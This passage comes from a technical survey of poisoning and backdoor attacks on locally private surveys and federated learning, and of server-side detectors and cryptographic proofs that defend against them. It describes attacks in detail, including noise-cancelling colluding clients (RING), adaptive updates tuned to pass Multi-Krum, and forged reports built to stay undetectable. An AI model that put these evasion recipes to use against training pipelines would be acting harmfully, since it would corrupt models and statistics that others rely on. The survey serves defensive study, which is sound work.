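| LDPSGD, photographs, VGG-Mini | 48.63 | 73.80 | 74.20 | 83.12 | 89.96 | 90.00 |
| LDPSGD, photographs, ResNet-18 | 36.75 | 54.03 | 60.57 | 90.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| LDP-FL, digits, VGG-Mini | 11.31 | 56.31 | 64.10 | 88.30 | 89.06 | 87.23 |
| LDP-FL, clothing, VGG-Mini | 18.88 | 55.26 | 48.27 | 87.01 | 89.03 | 87.90 |
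| LDP-FL, photographs, VGG-Mini | 32.92 | 60.79 | 71.85 | 88.86 | 83.11 | 89.54 |
| LDP-FL, photographs, ResNet-18 | 21.66 | 31.63 | 53.53 | 51.89 | 86.02 | 84.79 |

The results for PrivateFL were within about eight percentage points of those for LDPSGD in every case.

Bypassing the randomiser made the clearest difference for ResNet-18 under LDPSGD. Two clients that reversed their loss but kept the clipping and noise raised the error from 36.75% to 60.57%. When they skipped the clipping and noise, the model was no better than guessing.

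In the other cases, input tampering alone had already ruined the model. On the digits, reversed inputs raised the error from about 5% to 85%, and bypassing the randomiser raised it only to 88.65%. That is the error of a model that answers "1" for every picture, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. On the clothing images, bypassing the randomiser did not increase the damage from loss reversal under LDPSGD. The input version of the target-model attack destroyed the LDPSGD models completely, but this was due to the exaggerated uploads described above.

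For LDP-FL, the gap between the input and bypass columns overstates the importance of the randomiser. The reversed-loss client feeds in whatever weights its training produced, and most of these lie well inside the permitted range. A stronger input attack would claim the end of the range for every weight and then round honestly. As in the yes-or-no survey, bypassing the randomiser gains at most a factor of k over that attack, and k is only 1.18 on the photographs, where ε = 2.5. Most of the jump from 72% to 89% for VGG-Mini must then come from pushing the weights to extremes, which a client could do without touching the randomiser.

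### Clipping, noise and the room they leave

In LDPSGD, the server doesn't rescale the updates, because Gaussian noise averages to zero without correction. A corrupted client that skipped the noise but kept the clipping would therefore push the average no further than with the noise, only more steadily. The extra force comes from skipping the clipping, which an attacker could also do in federated learning without any privacy protection. Wang and colleagues' bypass always skips both steps, so their results can't separate the two effects.

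The server can clip updates itself, by shrinking any that are too long, but this is much less effective when noise accounts for most of an honest update's length. In the ResNet-18 experiment, each client holds about 2,500 photographs and uses about 250 of them per step, with C = 4. Under the published settings, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.008. Over 11 million entries, that gives a noise vector of length 27, while the averaged gradient can't be longer than 4. Over the five steps of a round, the noise reaches a length of about 60 and the honest signal at most 20, both before scaling by the learning rate.

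A server that doesn't want to shrink honest updates must therefore accept lengths of about 60. An attacker who leaves out the noise can send an update of that full length in a chosen direction, three times as long as clipping would allow. This allowance acts much like a debiasing factor, and it grows with the square root of the number of weights. The one-bit protocol of Cheu and colleagues avoids that growth when averaging gradients.

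The experiments used only twenty clients, which limits how far the results apply to real systems. Twenty might be realistic for a group of hospitals, but a company training on phones would have thousands or millions, and corrupting a tenth of those would be much harder. With so few clients, the noise that honest clients add also hardly averages out, so the models were weak even before the attacks. ResNet-18 under PrivateFL classified 63% of the photographs correctly at ε = 85, whereas *PrivateFL* reports 93.3% on the same dataset with 100 clients at ε = 2. The attacks might well succeed against the better model too, but the experiments don't show it.

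The privacy budgets of 13 and 85 are also very loose. At ε = 13, the formal guarantee allows a report to be about 440,000 times as likely with a given example as without it, and at ε = 85 the factor has 37 digits. Local noise harms deep learning enough that the researchers needed such values to get usable models. The LDPSGD results in the table therefore concern models with almost no formal privacy.

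### Filters that compare the updates

In ordinary federated learning, a server can test each update on its own images and discard the bad ones. Local noise largely rules this out, because a single LDP-FL upload contains only two different numbers per layer and the real model appears only after averaging. Checking the length of an upload doesn't help either, because with c = 0 every LDP-FL upload has the same length, honest or not. The server can still compare updates with one another, and Wang and colleagues tested two standard filters that do this.

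Multi-Krum selects updates that are close to others. With the study's settings, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its ten nearest neighbours, then averages the ten updates with the lowest totals. For each weight, trimmed mean sorts the 20 submitted values, drops the five highest and the five lowest, and averages the rest.

Trimming doesn't suit LDP-FL because every value is one of two numbers. If 12 clients send the upper number and 8 the lower one, dropping five from each end leaves 7 and 3, so a 60% majority becomes 70%. The researchers therefore used only Multi-Krum for LDP-FL.

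Multi-Krum worked well against attackers who did not account for the filters. With three corrupted clients on the clothing images, loss reversal through the input under LDPSGD raised the error from 22% to 31%, but the other eleven combinations of attack and protocol raised it by no more than about one percentage point. With trimmed mean, the same attacks raised the error from 22% to between 30% and 56%, and the worst results came from bypassing the randomiser under PrivateFL.

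The adaptive attack fits its updates inside whatever the filter accepts. It assumes that the corrupted clients can read all the honest uploads.

- Against Multi-Krum under LDPSGD and PrivateFL, they find the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the honest updates. After every round of reversed training, they pull their weights back until they are no further from that point than the nearest honest update. They can all send the same update, which lowers their scores further.
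- Against trimmed mean, they discard the five highest and five lowest honest values for each weight and keep their own value within the range of the rest.
- Against Multi-Krum under LDP-FL, they start from the number that most honest clients sent for each weight. They then switch some weights to the harmful choice, but no more than the number in which the closest honest client differs from the majority.

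The noise loosens all of these limits. If the rounding of a weight were a fair coin toss for 18 honest clients, each would disagree with the majority on about two weights in five, so the attacker could change that many. Under LDPSGD, the distance from the honest updates to the median is roughly the length of their noise. In the ResNet-18 experiment, that is the same factor of three as before.

With 15% of the clients corrupted, the adaptive attack raised the error above 60% under LDPSGD and PrivateFL with Multi-Krum, and with 20% it was close to 80%. Trimmed mean failed at a similar point, with errors of up to 90% on the digits and above 50% on the clothing. Attacks like this don't depend on local noise. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) had already tailored updates to get past filters of this kind in ordinary federated learning. ("Byzantine" means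 that a client may send anything at all.)

The filters worked best for simple tasks under LDP-FL, where the attacker needed 20–25% of the clients to do much damage on the digits and clothing. On the photographs, 5% was enough for VGG-Mini and 10% for ResNet-18. When clients held very different mixtures of classes, Multi-Krum got worse, and two corrupted clients could stop LDPSGD from learning the digits. Trimmed mean sometimes did better with such data. With this filter, three corrupted clients lowered LDPSGD's accuracy by only about 10%, perhaps because their own data were so lopsided that the filter dropped many of their values. Wang and colleagues describe both filters as strong when clients hold nearly identical data, which fits poorly with the failures above that occurred with such data.

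Stronger privacy made the filters weaker. At ε = 0.75, corrupting 5–10% of the clients allowed very effective attacks on LDPSGD and PrivateFL despite the filters. This makes geometric sense, since more noise spreads the honest updates more widely. In an LDP-FL experiment, training worked at ε = 0.674 and collapsed at ε = 0.673, which the researchers interpret as a critical threshold. However, the noise at the two settings differs by only about 0.1%, so chance differences between runs seem a likelier explanation.

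When clients hold similar data, an attacker could probably manage without reading the honest uploads. Reading them seems hard, because apps normally encrypt their traffic. A corrupted client that trains honestly but adds no noise gets an update near the middle of the honest ones, which the attacker can use in place of the median.

Multi-Krum needs each client's complete update, but LDP-FL's privacy budget of ε per weight depends on the server being unable to tell which weights came from the same client. Combining the two, which was the most robust option in the study, therefore gives up LDP-FL's main protection. Anonymous messages would also make it difficult for the server to stop one device from submitting several values for the same weight.

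### Backdoors hidden in the noise

A backdoor attack leaves the model working normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. In one of Naseri and colleagues' experiments, the attacker tried to make the model classify any digit as a 0 if the bottom-right pixel was white. Each round used 24 of the 2,400 clients, one of them corrupted. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 88% of the time. When every client, including the attacker, ran LDPSGD at ε = 3, the backdoor worked only 10% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell from about 92% to below 70%.

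The defence also depended on corrupted clients adding the noise. When they skipped it and honest clients kept it, the backdoor worked better than with no noise at all, because honest clients had weakened their own contributions while the attacker's stayed at full strength. Naseri and colleagues' main result, that local noise defends against backdoors, therefore holds only for attackers who can't change the training program.

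Skipping the noise can make an update easier to recognise, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, tested six filters and found that some caught noise-free updates easily, while honest noise hid the malicious updates but weakened the backdoor. Their own attack, RING, gets both advantages. The corrupted clients in a round each draw honest-looking Gaussian noise, z₁ to z_m, and then each subtracts the average of all m draws. Client j adds

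z_j − (z₁ + … + z_m)/m

to its clipped update. Each update looks noisy on its own, but the m noise terms add up to exactly zero, so the server's average contains the backdoor at full strength. The variance of each client's noise is (m − 1)/m of the honest amount, so six clients each show about 83% of it.

The experiments used 120 clients. Each round included 30 of them, six of which were corrupted. The table shows the backdoor's success rate, in per cent, on the handwritten digits at ε = 5 per example.

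| Server's filter | Honest noise | No noise | Cancelling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSight | 96 | 11 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Flame | 69 | 11 | 100 |
| MESAS | 80 | 100 | 98 |
| FreqFed | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| FLShield | 82 | 92 | 100 |

Multi-Krum kept 98% of the noise-free malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones, because independent noise drives honest updates apart. If each honest update carries noise of length L, two of them are about 1.4L apart, but a noise-free update is only about L from each, and two noise-free updates can be almost identical. Multi-Krum favours updates that are close to others, so it favours the noise-free ones. Wang and colleagues found that Multi-Krum rejected updates that bypassed the randomiser, but their attackers had also dropped the clipping, and a long enough update is far from the others whether or not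 it has noise.

Across four datasets and all six filters, RING's backdoor worked 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% with honest noise and 51.9% with no noise. But with only two corrupted clients, each one's noise is the exact negative of the other's, and two of the filters usually detected this. At ε = 10 on the digits, there was too little noise to conceal the attack, and its success rate fell to between 11% and 14% against Multi-Krum, Flame and FreqFed. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a stricter privacy budget made the attack harder to detect.

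The cancellation may be easier to detect than these results suggest. In a group of m clients, any two noise terms have a correlation of −1/(m − 1), which is −0.2 for six clients. Independent noise over 100,000 weights would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.01. A server that checked for negatively correlated pairs of updates should therefore find the group, as long as the noise is much larger than the signal. Li and colleagues didn't test such a check. An attacker who expected it could use a larger group, but even with 50 clients the correlation would still be about −0.02.

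Other countermeasures had little success in tests. Dropping updates at random prevents the noise from cancelling completely, but it reduced the model's accuracy more than it reduced the backdoor. Adding noise on the server cut the backdoor's success from 99.9% to 42%, but also cut accuracy from 88% to 11%. If all devices and connections were equally fast, a strict deadline might exclude corrupted clients, which need extra time to coordinate. Secure aggregation, which encrypts updates so that the server sees only their sum, would improve privacy but disable every filter that inspects individual updates.

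Defence research is moving towards designs that handle noise and malicious clients together. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) introduces Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, which combines robust averaging, clipping and two forms of momentum, and proves that it converges despite malicious clients. Momentum is a running average of past gradients, in which independent noise partly cancels. This should make honest clients look more alike and leave an attacker less room to distort the result.

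*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) also allows malicious clients to collude and to adapt to what they observe. Its privacy guarantee covers a client's whole participation, whereas LDPSGD protects only single examples. However, it assumes a server trusted with the individual updates. When the server adds the noise, a corrupted client has no noise of its own to skip or imitate, but it can still send a false update.

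## Checking reports on the server: what statistics can catch

A company may be unable to change the program on every phone, but it can change what its server does with the reports. Most server-side defences concern item counts, so the example here is an attack on item counts. An attacker adds about 20,500 fake accounts, 5% of the total, to a survey of 389,894 people in 102 American cities, and uses the maximal gain attack at ε = 1 to promote ten cities.

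### Rescaling the estimates

Cao and colleagues tried forcing impossible estimates, such as a total gain of 2.72 under kRR, back into a possible range. The server subtracts the smallest estimate, f_min, from every estimate and divides by the new total:

normalised share of v = (f_v − f_min) / (sum of all f_u − f_min).

They combined this with a method for finding and deleting fake accounts, which the next part explains.

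| Protocol | Gain with no defence | Normalisation | Deleting detected accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kRR | 2.72 | 0.43 | not applicable | not applicable |
| OUE | 1.58 | 0.46 | about 0 | about 0 |
| OLH | 1.18 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.43 |

Normalisation leaves the attacker with so much of the gain because it shifts and rescales all the estimates together. Under kRR, the ten targets' estimates add up to about 2.7, and the attack and the noise push the lowest city's estimate to about −0.05. Subtracting that minimum from all 102 estimates gives a total of about 6.3, of which the targets hold about 3.2, or half. Without the attack, they would have held about 7%.

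When the noise is large, the method also distorts surveys that are not under attack. In the same kRR survey without fake accounts, a city with 20% of the users would be estimated at about 7%, because the method adds the same amount to rare cities as to popular ones.

### Patterns that too many reports share

Every forged OUE row in the example has ones for all ten target cities. An honest device randomises each bit separately, so the chance that its row has this pattern is at most pq⁹, about 1 in 270,000. Among 410,000 accounts, one or two honest rows would have the pattern, and the attack adds 20,500.

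Cao and colleagues search for such patterns with frequent itemset mining, which lists sets of items that occur together in many records. The server compares the number of rows containing each set with a threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%. For a set of ten cities, the threshold is 14 rows. The server deletes every row that contains a flagged set, which removes almost all the fake accounts here.

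The method failed against attacks with one or two targets. With two, about 49,000 rows contain both, but the threshold is about 57,000 because it allows for every honest user living in one of the two cities. The server could set a tighter limit using its own estimates of how many people live in each. Even with the inflated estimates, it would expect only about 38,000 such rows. Cao and colleagues did not test a tighter limit.

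Under OLH, the server can treat each report as a row with a 1 for every item in the reported bin and run the same search. This worked against attacks on three to five targets. With ten targets, each fake account supports only about eight, and which eight varies between accounts. Few reports therefore support all ten, and the search flagged nothing.

An attacker can do the same on purpose under OUE by giving each row only some of the targets. In the experiments, this evaded the search even when each row left out only one target. The search probably missed the sets of targets these rows share because it lists only very common sets. Listing rarer ones would take much longer, since there are far more of them. The statistical threshold seems low enough to catch these sets. If each row supports nine of the ten cities, about 2,050 rows share each possible set of nine, and the threshold for nine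 is about 30.

Neither version of the search works under kRR, because each report names a single item and there is no combination of items to compare. The server can detect the attack only from the totals.

To detect an attack that promotes a single item, Cao and colleagues tried to identify the item instead of the fake accounts. The server picks a random item j and checks, for each of the most popular items, how often reports that support it also support j. This proportion tends to be lowest for the target, because fake reports support the target without any link to j. Cao and colleagues calculated that with 5% fake accounts, the test can mistake a genuinely popular item for the target once that item's true share exceeds a limit of 18% to 26%.

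### Subtracting the attackers' share

Instead of deleting accounts, the server can try to work out what the fake reports contributed and subtract it. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *LDPRecover*, start from the fact that the poisoned estimate is a weighted average of a genuine and a malicious one. If η is the number of malicious users divided by the number of genuine ones, then for every item

genuine share = (1 + η) × poisoned share − η × malicious share.

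The server knows neither η nor the malicious shares. The researchers set η to 0.2, well above the true 0.053 in their tests. For the malicious shares, they estimate only the sum over all items. If every malicious report supports exactly one item, that sum is

(1 − qd)/(p − q).

This is correct for kRR, where the sum is always 1. Under OUE with 102 cities at ε = 0.5, the formula gives about −306, because it subtracts the dozens of ones that noise normally adds to a row, and a row with a single 1 has none of them. The padded rows of the maximal gain attack have a normal number of ones, so the assumption is badly wrong for them. In the tests, each malicious user drew one target at random, so the OUE results are for a weaker attack than the one Cao and colleagues designed.

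The server then divides the malicious sum equally among all items with a positive poisoned estimate and subtracts each item's part. In the last step, called constrained inference, the server picks the list of non-negative shares adding up to 1 that is closest to the result.

In theory, this version does little more than an existing correction called Norm-Sub, which shifts all estimates by the same amount, chosen so that they sum to 1 once negative ones are set to zero. LDPRecover subtracts the same amount from every positive item, and the last step then shifts them all again, so the estimate of the malicious sum mostly cancels out. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent comparison in which LDPRecover reduced the attacker's gain about as much as Norm-Sub on one dataset and did worse than the paper's own correction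 on two others.

A second version uses a list of the targets, which the server might get by looking for sudden jumps in past data. It assigns the targets a malicious total of 1/(p − q), about 158 for kRR in this example, and spreads the remaining negative amount over the other items. Since η is almost four times too large, the server subtracts far too much from the targets, which explains why their estimates fell below the genuine ones in the tests. This version stops the attack, but a target that was already popular would lose its real share as well.

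Sun and colleagues tested both versions on the census cities and on San Francisco fire alarms (490 items, 667,574 users), with 5% malicious users and ε = 0.5. In most cases, the first version reduced the targets' gain to almost zero. In one census test, the typical error per city fell from about 30 percentage points to about 1, even with η set to 0.4.

On surveys that nobody had attacked, recovery raised the typical error on the census data under OUE from 0.6 to 2.3 points, because the method assumes that a sixth of the reports are false. But it cut the error on the fire alarm data under kRR, which was noisy, from 4.1 to 0.6 points. A company that runs the method on every survey would therefore lose accuracy under OUE when there is no attack.

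The estimate of the malicious sum fails against input tampering, as the mixture method for averages did. For this case, the researchers combined the estimate with the k-means method from the section on averages. Under kRR, the combination was 48.9% more accurate than k-means alone.

LDPGuard (2024) collects reports in two rounds. According to Li and colleagues, the server uses them to estimate the share of fake users and their strategy, then corrects the counts. Li and colleagues left LDPGuard out of their comparison because a second round may not be practical. Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, describe it as effective against three particular attacks. An attacker who changes strategy between rounds would presumably distort its estimates.

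### Counting the ones in each row

The padding in the maximal gain attack also leaves a trace, because it gives every forged row the same number of ones. With 1,024 items and ε = 1, each forged row has 275 ones, as do only about 2.8% of honest rows. If 50,000 of a million users send forged rows, the server receives about 77,000 rows with 275 ones instead of the expected 28,000.

Li and colleagues built a detector called Diffstats on this difference. It needs only the privacy budget, the number of users and the reports. The server works in three steps:

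1. It counts how many rows have each possible number of ones, compares the counts with the binomial distribution that honest noise should produce, and collects the rows from the most abnormal counts as suspects.
2. It finds the six items that the suspects support most often, and for every combination of these six it sets aside the suspects that support the whole combination.
3. It measures how well the remaining rows fit the honest distribution, using a chi-square statistic, and marks as fake the group whose removal gives the best fit.

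The server repeats this with a smaller set of suspects each time. The second step protects honest users, whose reports may contain a suspicious number of ones by chance but rarely support the same items.

Li and colleagues ran tests on synthetic data (1,024 items, a million users), emoji statistics (1,496 items, 218,477 users) and fire alarms (296 items, 723,090 users). They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if the server marks all the fake accounts and no others, and 0 if it finds none. Against the maximal gain attack, Diffstats scored about 0.8 in most cases, and the itemset search about 0.3. Diffstats also caught attackers who gave each row only some of the targets. On the synthetic data it took about two minutes, while the itemset search took around 40 minutes or ran past the one-hour limit.

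A score of 0.8 leaves some of the attack in place. If the server finds 80% of 50,000 fake accounts and 80% of its suspects are fake, it misses 10,000 fake accounts and deletes the reports of 10,000 honest users. Those honest reports happened to support the targets, so deleting them pushes the targets' estimates too low.

Diffstats works less well with few items, because honest rows then vary less in their number of ones. It is also weak when the server assigns the hash function or the signs, as is the detector for numerical distributions described earlier. It does not apply to kRR.

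### Reports that are too similar or too frequent

*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) mainly proposes a proof protocol for devices, but it also offers two server checks for companies that cannot change the client. Unlike the methods above, these checks have a proven limit on the total error that any forged reports can cause.

The first check is for RAPPOR, where each device sends a row of noisy bits. The server decodes each bit into a number, which at ε = 1 is 2.54 for a 1 and −1.54 for a 0. It then multiplies two users' rows place by place and adds up the products. Honest noise is independent, so positive and negative products mostly cancel, while two copies of one row give a large positive sum. The server discards both rows if the sum lies further from zero than

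b² + b(b − a)√(2d ln n),

where b and a are the decoded values of a 1 and a 0. With high probability, no honest row fails this test, provided that the attacker fixes the forged rows without knowing the honest ones. Forged rows that pass the test point in fairly different directions, so they partly cancel when the server adds them up.

Comparing all pairs of a million users over 4,095 items would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the server has an upper bound on the number of corrupted users, it can compare a random sample of rows with all the others and keep the same guarantee. If the bound is 10% of users, a sample of 640 rows is enough.

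The second check is for Hadamard Response, which uses a public table of +1s and −1s with one row for each item. The device sends the number of a column, usually one in which its item's row has a +1. The table has K columns, where K is the first power of two above d. Honest users spread over all of them, so the server limits the count of each column to

2n × 2e^ε/((e^ε + 1)K) + 5 ln(nK).

For a million users, 4,096 columns and ε = 1, the limit is about 825 reports per column. If 100,000 corrupted users all send the same column, the server counts at most about 825 of their reports.

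The table shows how the added error, summed over all items and measured in users, grows with the number of corrupted users, m. It leaves out constant factors.

| Protocol | Forged reports, no check | Forged reports, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| RAPPOR | md/ε | m × d^(3/4) × (log n)^(1/4)/ε |
| Hadamard Response | md/ε | (√(dmn) + d√(m log(nd)))/ε |

With a million users, 100,000 of them corrupted, and 4,095 items, the check cuts the limit to about a quarter for RAPPOR and about a sixteenth for Hadamard Response.

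In experiments with 4,095 items, 10% corrupted users and ε = 1, forged reports multiplied the error of Hadamard Response by about 125 with a million users. Clipping reduced the error to between 1.13 and 1.15 times its level when all users are honest. For RAPPOR with 10,000 users, the attack multiplied the error by about 12. The check, which deletes rows, brought the error to 5% below the honest level because deletion also removes noise. Neither check helped with three items. The RAPPOR check became effective somewhere between 63 and 255 items. With 63 items, even two identical rows usually stay below its limit.

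In these tests, all corrupted users sent the same report, which is the easiest pattern to catch. The checks would hardly hinder an attacker who wants to promote a few items. With 255 items and 10,000 users, ten shared targets add about 65 to the sum for two RAPPOR rows, whose limit is 718. Under Hadamard Response, half of the 4,096 columns support any one target, so an attacker could spread 100,000 reports over them at about 49 per column and stay far below the limit of 825.

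### Corrections that work for the attacker

Norm-Sub makes some attacks worse. Liao and colleagues attacked two protocols that estimate answers to range queries, such as the share of users aged 30 to 40. AHEAD splits the scale into a tree of progressively smaller ranges, while HDG uses grids that cover one or two attributes at a time. Both apply Norm-Sub to remove negative estimates.

Suppose a protocol asks about 16 ranges with OUE at ε = 0.5, and honest users are evenly spread, with about 6% in each. An attacker with 10% of the accounts sends rows with a 1 for the target range and 0s elsewhere. The target's estimate rises to 56%, and the other ranges fall below zero, as in the earlier attack on a distribution, here to about −25% each. The estimates now total about −320%, so Norm-Sub adds about 26 points to every range to bring the total to 100%. This raises the target to 83%. Each fake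 account added as much to the target's estimate as about five people would before the correction, and almost eight after it.

Liao and colleagues found that a fake user had five to ten times the influence of a normal one, and that the damage did not grow in proportion to the number of fake users. In AHEAD, the server also averages each range with the sum of its parts, so the attacker's false reports have to agree at every level of the tree. Liao and colleagues also proposed a detector for their attack, then designed an adaptive attack that evades it and remains effective.

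Norm-Sub also removes evidence of tampering. A total of −320% in the raw estimates would alert an operator, but the corrected estimates always add up to 100%. A server should therefore run its checks before the correction.

These corrections don't reorder the items, because normalisation preserves their ranking. Norm-Sub can turn several low estimates into zeros, but it never moves one item above another. If a company publishes only its top twenty items, neither correction removes a promoted item from the list. Cao and colleagues therefore relied on deleting fake accounts in their heavy-hitter tests. This reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero with five targets but left it at 100% with ten, because the protocol uses OLH.

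### What it costs to look honest

An attacker can also forge the noise. Li and colleagues designed the adaptive pattern attack to test their own detector. In this attack, the number of ones in each forged row follows the honest distribution. Diffstats scored zero against it on all three datasets, with 1% to 10% of users corrupted. Varying the number of ones doesn't weaken the attack, because it changes only the bits of items the attacker isn't targeting.

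Hiding the shared targets reduces the attack's gain more. In that test, each forged row supported only four of the ten targets, which reduces the total gain under OUE in the census example from 1.58 to about 0.28.

Li and colleagues then added a check that sums only the estimates too high to be noise around zero. In an honest survey, this sum should not exceed 100% by much, but promoted items push it over. Summing all the estimates would not reveal the attack, because forged rows with a normal number of ones keep that total near 100%. The test detected the adaptive attack almost every time when at least 5% of users were corrupted. At 1%, it was no better than guessing on the emoji data, and on the other datasets the result depended on the protocol. The test also works for kRR, with at least 88% accuracy in every setting, but those settings all had at least 1% corrupted users. In the earlier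 example, about 84 fake accounts among a million were enough for a believable kRR attack.

The definition of local privacy implies how much an attacker can gain while remaining completely undetectable. Let H be the distribution of honest reports from people who hold the target and P the distribution of honest reports from the whole population. No report is more than e^ε times as likely under P as under H, so the quantity

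(H − e^−ε P)/(1 − e^−ε)

is never negative and is itself a valid distribution of reports. If a share β of the accounts sends reports drawn from it, the server receives exactly what it would receive from an honest population in which a share

g = β/(1 − e^−ε)

of the people had switched to the target. No test of the reports can tell the two cases apart. At ε = 1, g is 1.58β, so 5% of the accounts have the effect of 7.9% of an honest population.

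The table shows the gains from 5% fake accounts in the census survey at ε = 1, leaving out the small correction for people who already hold the target.

| What the fake accounts send | One target, OUE | Ten targets, OUE | Ten targets, kRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best forged reports | 0.16 | 1.58 | 2.72 |
| Undetectable reports | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Honest reports of a target | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

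Under OUE, an attacker with one target gives up half of the gain to be completely undetectable, at any privacy budget. With ten targets, the attacker gives up about 95%. At ε = 0.1, each undetectable report would still count more than ten times. To construct these reports, the attacker needs to know roughly how popular every item is, which can be learned from companies that publish their survey results.

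## Proving that the device added its noise honestly

The undetectable attack works because the server sees only the reports. A company that can update the program on the device can require each device to attach a cryptographic proof that it took some answer, ran the prescribed randomiser on it with fair coin tosses and sent the result. An attacker can still install a patched program, but the server will reject any report without a valid proof. The proof must keep both the answer and the coin tosses secret.

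### Commitments and proofs

A commitment lets a device fix a value without revealing it. The version that most of these protocols use, Pedersen's, needs two public numbers, g and h. They come from a mathematical group in which anyone can raise a number to a power, but nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the power. Nobody may know which power of g equals h. To commit to x, the device picks a random r and sends

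C = g^x × h^r.

The random factor makes C look the same whatever x is. The device also can't switch to a different value later. To pass C off as a commitment to another value, it would need a second r that gives the same C, and finding one would reveal the power that links g and h. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so a server can add up the values without seeing them.

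A zero-knowledge proof lets the device convince the server that a statement about hidden values is true without revealing anything else. In Schnorr's protocol, one of the simplest, the device proves that it knows the secret exponent r in a public number C = h^r. It picks a random w and sends A = h^w. The server replies with a random number e, the challenge. The device answers with z = w + er, and the server checks that h^z = A × C^e.

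Someone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same A could calculate r as (z − z′)/(e − e′). A cheat who doesn't know r can therefore prepare for only one challenge and has to guess which one will come. The server learns nothing about r, because it could have written a convincing record of the exchange by itself, by picking z and e first and then calculating A = h^z / C^e.

More elaborate proofs cover any calculation that consists of additions and multiplications, and randomised response needs very few of them. Let x be the true answer (0 or 1), and let b be 1 if the coin tosses tell the device to flip it. The report is then

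y = x(1 − b) + (1 − x)b.

The device commits to x and b, sends y, and proves that this equation holds and that b(1 − b) = 0, which is true only if b is 0 or 1.

### Coins that neither side controls

These equations don't prevent cheating if the device picks b, because an attacker whose answer is no and who wants to report yes can set b to 1. If the server picks b, it can undo the flip. Both sides therefore have to contribute to the choice of b.

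At ε = ln 3, the device must flip its answer with probability one quarter. It picks two random bits and commits to them, and the server then sends two random bits of its own. Each final bit is 1 if the device's bit and the server's bit differ and 0 if they match, and the device flips its answer if both final bits are 1. For example, if the device holds 1 and 0 and the server sends 0 and 1, both final bits are 1 and the device flips. The final bits are random as long as one side chose its bits at random and the other side chose without knowing them. The server never sees the device's bits, so it can't tell whether the device flipped its answer.

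The device has to commit to its random bits before it sees the server's, or it could choose them to produce the report it wants. Sun and colleagues prove that a protocol with a single round trip, in which the server sends its contribution and the device replies once, is vulnerable whenever the device can calculate its own report. An attacker can run the honest program repeatedly with fresh bits and submit the first run that gives the desired report, with its valid proof. In the example, the attacker needs four runs on average to get a flip.

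The Fiat–Shamir method, a standard way of shortening proofs, has the same flaw. The prover calculates the challenge itself by hashing its earlier messages. This is safe for proving that a statement is true, because a false statement almost never yields an acceptable record, however often someone tries. But every sequence of coin tosses is acceptable, so Bell-Clark and colleagues warn that a device could retry until it gets the one it wants.

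### From political polls to long lists of items

The idea of verifying randomised response dates back to at least 2003, when Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa discussed cheating in political polls in *Cryptographic Randomized Response Techniques*. Voters tend to favour whoever leads in the polls, so a candidate's supporters have a reason to ignore the coin and always state their real preference. Their answers then count for more than those of people who follow the instructions.

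In their main protocol, the respondent prepares a row of hidden bits. For a flip probability of one quarter, three of four bits hold the true answer and one holds the opposite. The interviewer opens one bit at random through oblivious transfer, a protocol that reveals one item of a list to the receiver without telling the sender which. The respondent also has to prove that the proportions are right without revealing which answer is in the majority. She adds a fifth hidden bit, which is 0 if her answer is yes and 1 if it is no, and proves that

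(sum of the four bits) + 2 × (fifth bit) = 3.

For a yes this is 3 + 0 and for a no it is 1 + 2, so the same equation fits both.

The respondent never learns which bit the interviewer opened. Ambainis and colleagues designed it this way to prevent "selective halting", in which a respondent who knows the outcome breaks off the interview whenever it is about to record an answer they don't want. They also described more efficient protocols without this protection and suggested using them by default, switching to the stronger ones if too many respondents broke off. No protocol can stop respondents from refusing to take part or giving a false answer.

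Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*, extended the hidden row to kRR, OUE and OLH. Under kRR with 100 items and e^ε = 3, a row of 102 slots gives exactly the right probabilities, with three slots for the user's item and one for each of the other 99. The device must prove that every slot holds one of the 100 items, which takes a separate set of numbers for each pair of slot and item, or 10,200 sets in all.

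For most privacy budgets, no short row gives exactly the right probabilities. A longer row comes closer but takes more computing and bandwidth. The length also has to suit the number of items. With 100 items, 1,000 slots and ε = 1, the published rule for filling the row gives the true item the same share as every other, so the report would carry no information. OUE is easier to approximate but needs a separate row for each of d bits. In all three protocols, the server learns the outcome and the device does not, so Kato and colleagues could treat aborted runs as harmless.

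Song, Xu and Zhu reduced this overhead in *Efficient Defenses Against Output Poisoning Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2023). *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) describes the 2023 method as a spot check. The device commits to a row with the right proportions, and the server asks it to open some of the entries. These give the server a noisy report and evidence that the device filled the row correctly. The overhead still rises with the precision of the probabilities, and Bontekoe and colleagues see no efficient way to extend the method to other randomisers.

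### A valid proof that stops nothing

These protocols need a conversation between the device and the server, which is awkward for phones that are often offline. In May 2025, Bell-Clark and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed designs in which the device sends a single message per report. They pointed out that a device can cheat with a single message if it learns the result of the coin tosses before it states its answer, even if the tosses are fair and it can't influence them. An attacker who wants to report yes claims its true answer is no if the tosses mean the answer will be flipped, and yes if they don't. The report is yes either way, and the proof is valid because the device did apply honest noise to the answer it claimed.

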